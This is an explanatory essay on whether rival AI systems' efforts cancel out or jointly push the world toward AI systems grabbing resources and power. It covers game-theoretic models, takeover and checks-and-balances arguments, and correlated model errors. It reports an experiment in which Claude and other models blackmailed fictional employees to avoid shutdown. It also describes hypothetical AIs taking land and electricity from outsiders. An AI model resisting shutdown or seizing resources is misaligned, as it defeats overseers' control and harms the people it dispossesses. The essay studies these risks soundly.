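# Whether Rival AI Systems Cancel Each Other Out or Push the World in the Same Direction

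## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose that two powerful AI systems share the world. One, the calculator, tries to compute as many digits of pi as it can. The other, the blocker, tries to make sure that nobody ever computes another digit. No outcome can satisfy both. Yet both need computing power, the calculator to work out digits and the blocker to find and break into the machines doing so. Both also need electricity, and both do better if nobody can switch them off or restrict them.

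People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what a rivalry like this would do to everyone else. One view is that the two efforts would cancel out, because each system would undo much of what the other does and neither would get the world it is working towards. If one tried to take everything, the other would have a motive to stop it and perhaps the means.

The other answer is that the efforts add up. The calculator and the blocker compete for chips and power stations, but both push towards a world in which AI systems hold more of these and face fewer restrictions. A town that wanted the electricity for its homes loses it whichever wins. The town is an outsider, meaning a party that the rivalry affects but whose goals none of the rivals serves.

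These answers may contradict each other less than they seem to, because the claim that rival systems cancel out is mostly about the digits of pi, while the claim that their effects add up is mostly about the electricity. Explaining this further requires some terms.

### Optimizers and their goals

An optimizer is a system that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some goal. It need not be conscious or very sophisticated. A program that plays perfect checkers is an optimizer, though it steers only the result of a game. Saying that an optimizer "wants" an outcome means that it steers towards that outcome.

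Many of the arguments concern agents, a narrower class. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the outside world, hold beliefs about it, and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. For the calculator, digits of pi are the final goal and chips are an instrumental one, so it would have no use for chips that stopped producing digits. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People usually value staying alive for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine might place no such value on its survival and still protect itself, because it can do more for its goal if it is still around.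 An instrumental goal also doesn't have to feel like an urge. Bostrom's example is the tax return, which people fill out with hardly any drive to do so, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things.

An instrumental goal can serve one final goal or many. A faster formula for pi is useful to a system that calculates pi and to few others. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a more widely useful goal from Atari video games, where avoiding death helps both a program trying to finish the game and a program trying to satisfy a built-in curiosity. More generally, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final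 goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as candidates.

Bostrom's discussion of resources mostly concerns a system without serious rivals. He notes that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and in 2012 he thought nobody yet fully understood how such strategic considerations would affect his analysis. The calculator and the blocker each face a rival of similar power, so this caveat applies to them.

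### Optimization power in bits

Optimization power is how strongly a system steers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, and some account of how likely each outcome would be with no optimizer at work. If all the outcomes are equally likely, the rest is counting. Take the outcome that the system reached, count every outcome that ranks at least as high (including that one), and divide by the number of all outcomes. This gives the chance of doing as well by luck. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that chance:

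optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the calculator brings about the best one. That would happen by chance one time in 1,024, and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, so the calculator has exerted 10 bits. If it had reached only the 256th best, it would have exerted 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

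The figure depends on which ranking is used. The blocker ranks the same 1,024 outcomes in reverse, so the calculator's best outcome is the blocker's worst. In the blocker's ranking, all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as that one, so it scores log₂(1,024/1,024) = log₂(1) = 0 bits.

The number of bits also depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky's baseline is a world without optimizers. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals of this kind, instead uses what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The choice between these baselines matters much more once there is a rival. Suppose the calculator gets an outcome in the middle of its own ranking, despite everything the blocker can do. That is 1 bit measured against pure chance, the same as calling a coin toss correctly, but it could be many bits measured against what the blocker would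 have done if left alone.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems, and the measure is useful mainly as a standard for thinking clearly. It also leaves out how much a system uses up in reaching its goal, which matters a lot for the question of rival AIs. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The coin already had an even chance of that, so the AI can exert only about 1 bit. It exerts no more if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy, to power its checks that the coin is gone. The 1-bit figure doesn't count the loss to anyone who had other plans for the star.

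Yudkowsky's post makes a related point about physics, that an optimizer brings order to the things it cares about by moving disorder into things it doesn't care about. In his example, a person flips a switch that saves the world, and a photon of waste heat drifts harmlessly into space. But whether the disorder is harmless depends on who lives in the part of the world that receives it. In the fight over pi, the town's electricity is one of the things neither side cares about.

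### Singletons, multipolar worlds and games

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several powerful agents coexist and none dominates. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines the AI version as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

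The number of agents in a world does not settle which of the two it is. A singleton may contain any number of agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does. And if all sufficiently advanced agents came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton. The number is even less informative for software, which can copy itself. Bostrom suggested in a 2012 paper that, for some purposes, it makes more sense to distinguish such agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. By that measure, a million copies of the calculator are one side in the dispute.

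The 2005 paper already contains both answers about rivalry. In a divided world, a state that ruins its economy may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, and its neighbours may intervene. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. But independent powers can also fall into arms races or a scramble for resources in space, and a singleton could prevent both. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) presents much the same considerations, noting that distributed systems such as the internet and ecological networks are resilient but that decentralization by itself guarantees nothing.

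The tools for analysing a multipolar world depend on how many rival AIs it has. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a self-described highly speculative blog essay, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. Game theory can model an oligopoly move by move, while a fully diluted world calls for economics and evolutionary theory.

In game theory, a constant-sum game is one in which the players' payoffs always add to the same total, so one player's gain is the others' loss. Two heirs dividing a fixed sum of money are playing such a game. The total excludes any effects on outsiders. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, when everyone at a football match is standing to see, nobody sees better by sitting down. An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it, since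 the crowd would see just as well, and be more comfortable, if they all sat.

### Several leading developers, many agents

The world of December 2026 is multipolar in the sense that several companies have models of similar strength. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one Intelligence Index. Anthropic's latest model leads the index with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported on November 18 that Google had 61 points.

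The order changes quickly. When the current version of the index came out on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google had taken the lead with 59, and by mid-November Anthropic had regained it. The order also depends on the test. In the October results, no model came first on all nine evaluations, and five developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, each had a model that came first on at least one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used its own set of 206 tasks, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Anthropic's model. A second tier of models scored well below the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader, when Moonshot had not yet released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained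 model. The best models that anyone could already download and run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives a rough condition for when a close race would stop being close. A self-improving AI pulls ahead permanently only if its capability doubles in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. The essay took three to six months to be the typical time for training a successor in January 2026, and at that pace a lead of a few weeks is too short for many doublings. The public scores are consistent with this, but they don't cover systems that companies haven't released.

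The few developers each run many copies of their models at once, and users give these agents separate tasks that sometimes conflict. Tarsney describes the usual arrangement: a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and a surrounding program carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. As of late 2026, these agents can work unaided for some time. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes about 44 minutes on an average task in the Intelligence Index.

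Most of the arguments about rival AIs concern systems much more autonomous than today's agents, which mostly work on tasks that someone else has set. The calculator and the blocker each have one goal, keep it indefinitely, and gather resources for themselves. The difference may not be only one of degree. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to assume a unitary optimizer, with one overriding goal that determines all the others. People are not like that, and language models are even less so, because they learn from texts that express very diverse values and can give answers that imply inconsistent values when the prompt changes. Such a model may not have a side in any lasting rivalry, although the companies that train it do, and they already compete for chips and electricity.

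## What it means for rival efforts to cancel or to add up

An agent's optimization power in bits is measured against its own ranking of the outcomes, so subtracting one rival's bits from the other's doesn't show whether their efforts cancel.

In the example with 1,024 outcomes, the blocker ranks the outcomes in the reverse of the calculator's order. The calculator's best outcome gives it 10 bits and the blocker 0, while an outcome in the middle of the list gives each of them about 1 bit, so the sum falls from 10 to about 2. An outcome drawn at random scores about 1.4 bits on average in each ranking, for a total above 2, because outcomes near the top of either list score so many bits.

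Subtracting one system's bits from the other's also fails to predict the result, because the result depends on which moves each side has, and bits don't measure that. Suppose that each system could get its best outcome if the other did nothing, so each is capable of 10 bits. The difference is zero, which looks like a stalemate, but if the blocker moves last, it may be able to undo everything the calculator did.

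The two scores also leave out the town that wanted the electricity. An outcome that both systems rank in the middle could be the one the town ranks last. To compare the rivals' effects, we need a measure that doesn't depend on any party's preferences, such as tonnes of ore mined, hectares of land taken or megawatts of electricity drawn.

Discussions of power have the same problem. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines whether humans would lose power if AI systems gained it. Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum", partly because gains and losses can add to zero only if both can be expressed in a common measure.

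Once there is a yardstick, "cancel" and "add up" can have exact meanings. They come from comparing four situations, here with invented numbers:

| Yardstick | Neither system | Calculator alone | Blocker alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi computed in a year (trillions) | 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Electricity the systems draw (megawatts) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Efforts cancel on a yardstick when the two systems together change it less than either would alone. They cancel completely when the yardstick ends up where it would have been without them, as the digits do here. Efforts add up when both systems push the yardstick the same way and together move it further than either would alone, as with the electricity.

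### Many small pushes in one direction

The electricity example assumes both systems draw as much power as they can. A simple model can make the more cautious assumption that each agent puts nearly all its effort into its own final goal and only a little into something all the agents want.

We can represent each agent's push as an arrow of length 1. A part of length 0.1 points in a direction that all the agents share, such as towards more electricity for AI systems. The rest points towards the agent's own goal, at right angles to the shared direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. The agents' goals are unrelated, so these longer parts point in random directions.

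The shared parts simply add, and *N* agents push 0.1 × *N* in the shared direction. The other parts partly undo each other, like the steps of someone who turns at random before each one. To find the square of the distance covered, add up the squares of the steps and then a term for each pair of steps. That term is positive when the two steps point roughly the same way and negative when they point roughly opposite ways, so these terms average out to zero. The typical distance is therefore the length of one step times the square root of the number of steps:

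shared push = 0.1 × *N*

everything else ≈ 0.995 × √*N*

A single agent's own goal outweighs the shared push by 0.995 to 0.1. With 100 agents, the shared push is 10 and everything else comes to about 9.95, so the two are almost equal. With 10,000 agents, the shared push is 1,000 and everything else comes to about 99.5.

The 10,000 agents exert 10,000 units of push between them, but the net push is only about 1,005 units, so about nine-tenths of the effort cancels out. The rest adds up and moves the world in the direction the agents share. This doesn't settle whether such a crowd amounts to a single optimizer. Bales similarly argues that small demands for resources can add up. One AI system with modest goals probably wouldn't need enough to stop people from living well, but a large enough number of them might, just as locusts can strip an area of its plants.

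When final goals are exactly opposed, the shared push is easy to see even with only two systems. The parts unique to the calculator and the blocker cancel completely, which leaves a push of 0.2 towards more electricity for AI systems.

The model depends on several assumptions, including the invented figure of 0.1 for the shared part. If that figure were 0.01, it would take about 10,000 agents for the shared push to equal the rest.

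The model also assumes that the agents' own goals are independent of each other, which would be false for copies of the same AI. Suppose that the 10,000 agents are 100 copies each of 100 models, and that copies of the same model have the same goal. The agents' own goals then add up to about 995, nearly as much as the shared push of 1,000. With 2,000 copies each of only five models, they add up to about 4,450, and the combined effect depends mostly on what those five goals happen to be. The balance depends on the number of different goals, however many agents there are. The model therefore supports the "add up" view less in a world with a few leading developers than in one with thousands of unrelated systems. But the shared push is 1,000 in every version, so the town loses the same amount of electricity to it.

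Finally, the model is linear, meaning that each push has the same effect whatever the others do. Real pushes often interact. For example, two companies can't both drain the same river. One agent may also destroy another, which removes a push from the sum, or alarm it into pushing harder.

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a blog post, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that cooperate. As a group becomes larger and more varied, fewer subgoals are useful to all its members, and any that remain are useful for almost any goal. The post assumes that the members' final goals don't conflict, and says that conflict would make things much more complicated. The arrow model doesn't need this assumption because its agents don't cooperate, but it does need them to actually share a direction.

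Tarsney offers one account of what that direction could be. An agent's choices give it access to a set of lotteries, meaning the probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes, and the agent gains power when this set grows. If the set grows in every direction, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want the gain. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might have this effect, though only with quite a bit of idealization. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so which choice gives an agent more power may depend on what the agent wants. The idea of a single shared direction therefore applies better to resources such as energy than to power in general.

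### Power for one rival and power for the other

A more serious difficulty is that "I alone shall rule" is a convergent goal, but each agent has a different "I" in mind. A commenter on *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* makes this point with the film *Highlander*, in which immortals fight until only one is left to win the power of all the others. If the calculator wants power for the calculator and the blocker wants power for the blocker, they may be using the same word for opposite directions, and then even the shared parts of their arrows would cancel.

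*Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) traces this view of power through political thought. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that "equal powers opposed, destroy one another", so only the excess of one person's power over another's counts. The international relations theorist Robert Gilpin argued that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss, even when both are getting richer. John Mearsheimer, who works in the same field, holds that each state's overriding goal is to maximize its share of world power.

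The difficulty mostly goes away if we separate share (who holds a resource) from total (how much of it the rivals have taken between them). Suppose rivals A and B each hold 30 units of land and an outsider holds the remaining 40. The table shows what several moves would do.

| Move | A | B | Outsider | A's share of the rivals' land | Rivals' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% | 60 |
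| A and B each take 10 from the outsider | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 80 |
| Only A takes 10 from the outsider | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% | 70 |
| A takes 10 from B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 60 |
| Each blocks the other | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% | 60 |

When both rivals take 10 from the outsider, neither gains on the other, so their efforts cancel if judged by share. But their total rises from 60 to 80, and the outsider loses half its land. When each blocks the other, nothing changes, including their shares. Someone who looked only at which rival was ahead couldn't tell these two cases apart.

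Mearsheimer's states would also be satisfied with the first of these cases, since A and B each go from 30% to 40% of the land. The outsider isn't safe even if the rivals care only about their lead over each other. If A takes land from the outsider and B doesn't, B falls behind by 40% to 30%. So B has a reason to take land as well, even though neither is ahead afterwards.

Game theory has a general version of this separation. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) explains that every two-player game splits in exactly one way into two simpler games. One is a zero-sum game, meaning a constant-sum game with a total of zero. The other is a team game, in which both players always get the same payoff. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits this observation to Kalai and Kalai. The arithmetic is short. If A gains *a* and B gains *b*, then

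team part = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 for each player

zero-sum part = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 for A, and the same amount with a minus sign for B

When A and B each take 10 from the outsider, the team part is 10 for each and the zero-sum part is 0. When A takes 10 from B, the team part is 0 and the zero-sum part is 10 for A and −10 for B. When only A takes 10 from the outsider, the team part is 5 for each and the zero-sum part is 5 for A and −5 for B. Both parts can be large at the same time. In an example from *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, one combination of moves gives the first player 600 and the second 80, so the team part is 340 for each and the zero-sum part is 260 for the first player and −260 for the second.

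The word "team" can mislead, because A and B can get the 10 each without agreeing on anything or even communicating. Their game also leaves out the outsider's loss of 20. The split requires payoffs in a common unit, so it works for land or electricity but not for the calculator's bits and the blocker's bits.

Political writers noticed the same pattern long before game theory. Machiavelli, as Read interprets him, thought that the Senate and the people of Rome could both gain power only by conquering someone else together, and that without an external enemy they would turn on each other. The sociologist Talcott Parsons called the power of A over B "distributive" and the power of A and B together "collective". According to the reference entry *collective and distributive power*, collective power appears when people cooperate to enhance their joint power over a third party. In the land example,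 however, A and B gain ground on the third party without cooperating.

William Riker, who studied political coalitions, proposed treating democratic politics as pure conflict to concentrate on how to win, though he admitted that the participants also have common interests. Read objects that this makes those interests look like mere background. If a contest between AI systems were analyzed the same way, most of its effects on everyone else could be treated as background.

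### Power to act and power over others

"Power" can mean two things, which Bales calls power-to and power-over, and only power-over has to involve a loss for someone else. Someone's power-to is the extent to which they can undertake a broad range of actions. Their power-over another person is the extent to which they can get that person to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

Everyone can gain power-to at once. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may become rich while the patients become healthier, leaving all of them able to do more. But domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power-over, requires someone to be dominated. Legitimate power-over may do no harm, as when a good basketball coach directs a team that has agreed to it.

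Bales reads instrumental convergence as basically a claim about power-to: agents with many different goals want to be able to do things. So it would be a mistake to argue that AI systems will gain power, that power always comes at someone's expense, and that humans must therefore lose it. The first premise is about power-to, and the second is true only of domination.

Power-over also isn't always a fixed quantity that two rivals divide between them. Read cites the international relations scholar David Baldwin, who observed that A's ability to get B to do something can grow at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it. This can happen when two firms come to rely on each other's parts. And although A and B can't both dominate each other, they can both gain power over a third party. If each controls half of the town's power stations, each can make demands of the town. There are also theorems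 about when one player's power in a game comes at another's expense.

A gain in power-to for AI systems may or may not take something from people, depending on how the systems get it and what they do with it. Bales gives the example of getting more of a resource. An agent that develops a new mining technology can increase the amount of ore available, perhaps for others as well as for itself. But an agent can also steal ore, or take it from a limited, easily reached stock and leave less for everyone else.

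Outsiders can lose influence even if nobody takes anything from them. If A and B each claim 10 units of land that had no owner, the outsider still has its 40 units, but out of 120 instead of 100. Bales describes an extreme case where humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems use those in the rest of the galaxy. People might live well in such a world and still have no say in most of what civilization does. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends partly on values, and Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

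### When taking from others is cheaper than taking from a rival

Whether rival efforts add up depends largely on where each rival can most easily get more resources. Bales notes that theft may happen when it is easier than acquiring a resource from scratch. The same reasoning applies to choosing between taking from a rival and taking from someone else.

In the earlier example, the two rivals hold 30 units of land each and the outsider holds 40. Suppose each rival has 20 units of effort to use, and that taking a unit of land requires 2 units of effort against the outsider and 5 against the other rival, which is better defended. Each rival can then take 10 units of land from the outsider or 4 from its opponent. If both target the outsider, their combined land rises from 60 units to 80. If they target each other, each gains 4 units and loses 4, so they use 40 units of effort and their holdings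 don't change. A rival that wants land will therefore target the outsider, whatever its opponent does.

Rival efforts add up when it is easier to take from nature or from outsiders than from the rival, and they tend to cancel when taking from the rival is easier. This test doesn't depend on the rivals' final goals.

The test needs adjusting if the rivals care about their lead as well as their land. Taking one unit of land from B moves A two units further ahead, because A gains one and B loses one. Taking a unit from the outsider moves A only one unit further ahead. So an agent that cares only about its lead will choose the outsider only if taking a unit from the outsider requires less than half as much effort as taking one from its rival. Suppose each unit requires an effort of 2 to take from the outsider and 5 to take from the rival. The agent will still choose the outsider, because a total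 effort of 20 takes 10 units from the outsider, which improves its lead by 10, or 4 units from the rival, which improves it by 8. If the effort required to take a unit from the rival fell to 3, the same total effort would take almost 7 units from the rival and improve the lead by more than 13. An agent that cared only about its lead would then attack its rival, while one that cared only about its own land would still take from the outsider.

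The rivals will probably take the easiest land first, so each further unit will be harder to take. An outsider with 20 units left may also defend them harder than it defended the first 20. Eventually A and B may become easier targets for each other than the outsider is. Their efforts would then add up for a while and cancel afterwards, much as Machiavelli expected of Rome once it ran out of enemies. By then the outsider has already lost the land, and fighting between A and B does not return it.

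A rival can also use its effort to stop the other from taking land. For an agent that cares only about its lead, stopping the rival from taking a unit is worth as much as taking one, so it will block whenever blocking takes less effort. If both rivals block successfully, the outsider keeps all 40 units without having to defend them. An agent that cares only about its own land gains nothing directly from blocking. It has a reason to protect the outsider only if it expects the rival to use the extra land against it later.

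## The argument that rival AIs hold one another in check

Optimists about a multipolar world think that rival AIs would often have strong reasons to block one another's gains, including gains made at an outsider's expense. If the optimists are right, powerful AIs would police each other, and people could live fairly safely among them without being able to control any of them.

The novelist and astrophysicist David Brin makes the fullest case in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* He argues that rivals have restrained powerful people, though imperfectly, because they had their own reasons to expose and obstruct them. He calls this reciprocal accountability and finds it in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. Preachers also urged powerful people to behave well for thousands of years, but Brin thinks this swayed ordinary people a little and the worst abusers not at all.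 He expects no better from ethical rules programmed into a machine, since a clever enough machine would learn to read them like a lawyer. He concludes that anyone who fears that one AI will get out of control should want more AIs that are just as smart and have a vested interest in stopping any one of them from dominating.

One of Brin's models is the US Constitution. James Madison defended it in Federalist No. 51 (1788), partly on the ground that it set one official's ambition against another's. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter, applies the same idea to AI. It compares aligning a superintelligence to the founders' task of building a powerful institution out of people whose motives they couldn't trust. The founders gave each official as little power as the job required and enabled institutions to block one another. This made government slower, but they cared more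 about avoiding tyranny than about creating the best possible government. The chapter recommends a similarly modest aim for AI. It also suggests that an AI that is only a small player among many has its own interest in upholding a framework that restrains them all.

OpenAI's founders made a related argument in December 2015. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). When a journalist asked whether this might empower a Dr. Evil, Sam Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes this exchange to criticize it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in 2024 that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He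 said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. LeCun also considers control of AI by a few companies a bigger danger than anything else, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

Brin's argument could work even if every AI were selfish. Altman and LeCun assume that the good AIs will outnumber or outclass the bad ones, which is closer to majority rule than to a balance of power. The TIME interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that Americans can already buy guns. Alexander's more basic objection was that talk of good and bad people using AI assumes that anyone can control it. Alexander thought that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, the world would probably end up with many roughly equal AIs, which people could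 adjust until the AIs cooperated. If it improved suddenly, publishing the designs would let the most careless developer set the pace. Alexander imagines sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb that usually explodes on the workbench, which would prevent any country from monopolizing the bomb but make nobody safer.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes many specialised systems instead of a few general agents. Each would have a bounded task, and some would review, test or attack what the others produced. Drexler thinks developers can keep such systems from colluding, but Yudkowsky disputes this.

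### How the checks would work

Deterrence affects whether a rival decides to attack. Suppose that an AI would gain 100 units of resources from a successful attack and lose 50 from a failed one. If it cares only about its expected resources, it will attack whenever the chance of success is above one in three. If its rivals can threaten to raise the loss from a failed attack to 400, it will attack only when the chance is above four in five. For the threat to work, the rivals must be able to tell who attacked them, and enough of them must survive to retaliate.

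Exposing an AI's wrongdoing requires a rival that can spot it, a reason for the rival to report it, and someone who will act on the report. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short essays by Brin, Hanson and Godwin, Brin suggests that AIs might catch faults in each other that people would miss. People would only have to judge the accusation, as a jury can follow the evidence of a fraud it could never have uncovered.

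Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, suggests letting AIs earn memory, processor time or access to other resources by reporting on their rivals. Brin also wants the most powerful AIs to have separate identities, because otherwise there would be no distinct rivals to do the reporting. More recently, Brin has called for every AI agent to have a unique digital licence (Techstrong TV, *The 50-Year Mistake*, 2026). An AI that earns computing power by accusing its rivals also has a reason to invent accusations, so the scheme depends on how well people or institutions check them.

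Rivals that are each too weak to stop the leader may be able to stop it together, by forming a blocking coalition. Suppose that the leading AI has 40 units of strength and two others, A and B, have 30 each. Neither could hold off the leader alone, but together they have 60. A could instead help the leader defeat B and take half of B's strength. That would leave the leader with 55 units and A with 45, and A would have no ally left against the leader. If A foresees this, it will side with B.

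Defensive AI differs from all of these because it makes attacks fail whether or not the attacker fears the consequences. Drexler proposes preparing before dangerous agents exist. Highly capable specialised systems would invent attacks and design defences against them, in simulations biased in the attacker's favour. Society would then put the defences in place with resources to spare. Drexler thinks a world prepared this way could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share human values.

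The whole case rests on four premises:

- The rivals are independent, so they don't all go wrong together.
- They are of comparable strength.
- Each gains by stopping the others.
- They stop one another in ways that spare outsiders.

Brin asks for independence, rough equality and the right incentives, and admits that this is "a difficult situation to set up". The premise about outsiders gets much less attention.

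### When the weak oppose the strong

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when one state becomes too powerful and no authority stands above them all, other states tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Scholars of international relations call this balancing, and they call joining the stronger side bandwagoning.

Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East for *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) and found that balancing was much more common than bandwagoning. But he thought states balance against threats rather than strength alone. A strong state seems more threatening if it is nearby, has weapons suited to attack and appears to have aggressive intentions. Walt also expected weak states to bandwagon more often than strong ones, especially when no ally could help them in time. Randall Schweller added in 1994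 that states sometimes join the winner for a share of the spoils. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won.

Much the same reasoning would apply to self-interested AIs. If the leader has 60 units of strength and A and B have 20 each, a coalition of A and B has only 40. A can no longer save itself by siding with B, and may do better by offering to help the leader. So rivals can block the leader only if their combined strength exceeds the leader's, and they have to act while it still does. An AI that improved itself quickly could go from 40 units to 60 before its rivals had formed a coalition. Rivals also might not unite against a leader that seemed harmless.

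An AI's strength relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute ability. Bostrom uses "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking, in which one agent far exceeds the rest of civilization combined. Drexler points out that, by this definition, at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI with abilities that are enormous by today's standards would have no superpowers in a world where others had the same abilities.

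Even when a coalition would win, each member may prefer to let the others do the work. Suppose that stopping the leader takes 10 units of resources, that either A or B could supply them alone, and that each would gain 15 units from seeing the leader stopped. Each would rather keep its 10 units and let the other act. Mearsheimer calls this buck-passing. It can delay resistance until the leader is too strong to stop, so the leader may go unchecked even though every rival would benefit from stopping it.

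### Whether different AIs go wrong together

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, objected to the independence premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that people vary enormously, but AI companies train and align their systems with broadly similar techniques, which may fail in all the systems at once. Because training is so expensive, all the systems may even derive from a very small number of base models. He adds that a small fraction of misaligned AIs might do great harm with technologies that favour attack, even if the rest were good.

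A calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of turning against people. If these chances are independent, the probability that more than half of them turn is about 1 in 7,000. If one shared flaw determines whether all ten turn, the probability is 1 in 10.

Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was about to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. The scenario was artificial, but the results show that models from competing companies can misbehave in the same way.

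Most of the other evidence is about wrong answers. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly. If the models' errors were unrelated, the two would often have chosen different wrong answers.

One dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so two students who had never met would probably also agree more often than the random baseline.

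Kim and colleagues also found that coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points in the larger group of models and 2 points in the smaller one, so most of the similarity remained when models came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. Two of the optimists' premises are therefore in tension, because the strongest AIs, which would have to check each other, may also be the most alike.

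The similarity especially weakens rival AIs' ability to expose one another's faults. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, the grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

They also simulated a job market with 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently. Some of the agreement between firms may have been justified, since some applicants fit the job badly, but having 20 employers helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had ranked them independently.

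Later studies point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors in forecasting and found a correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that rise and fall together perfectly. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters, where *k* is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between each pair:

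effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of models is about 1.2, though *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 1.3. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, and the vote had no way to pick them out. Still, the result looks better for exposure than for coalitions, because a coalition needs many rivals to recognize a danger. Exposure may need only one, if people can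 check what it tells them.

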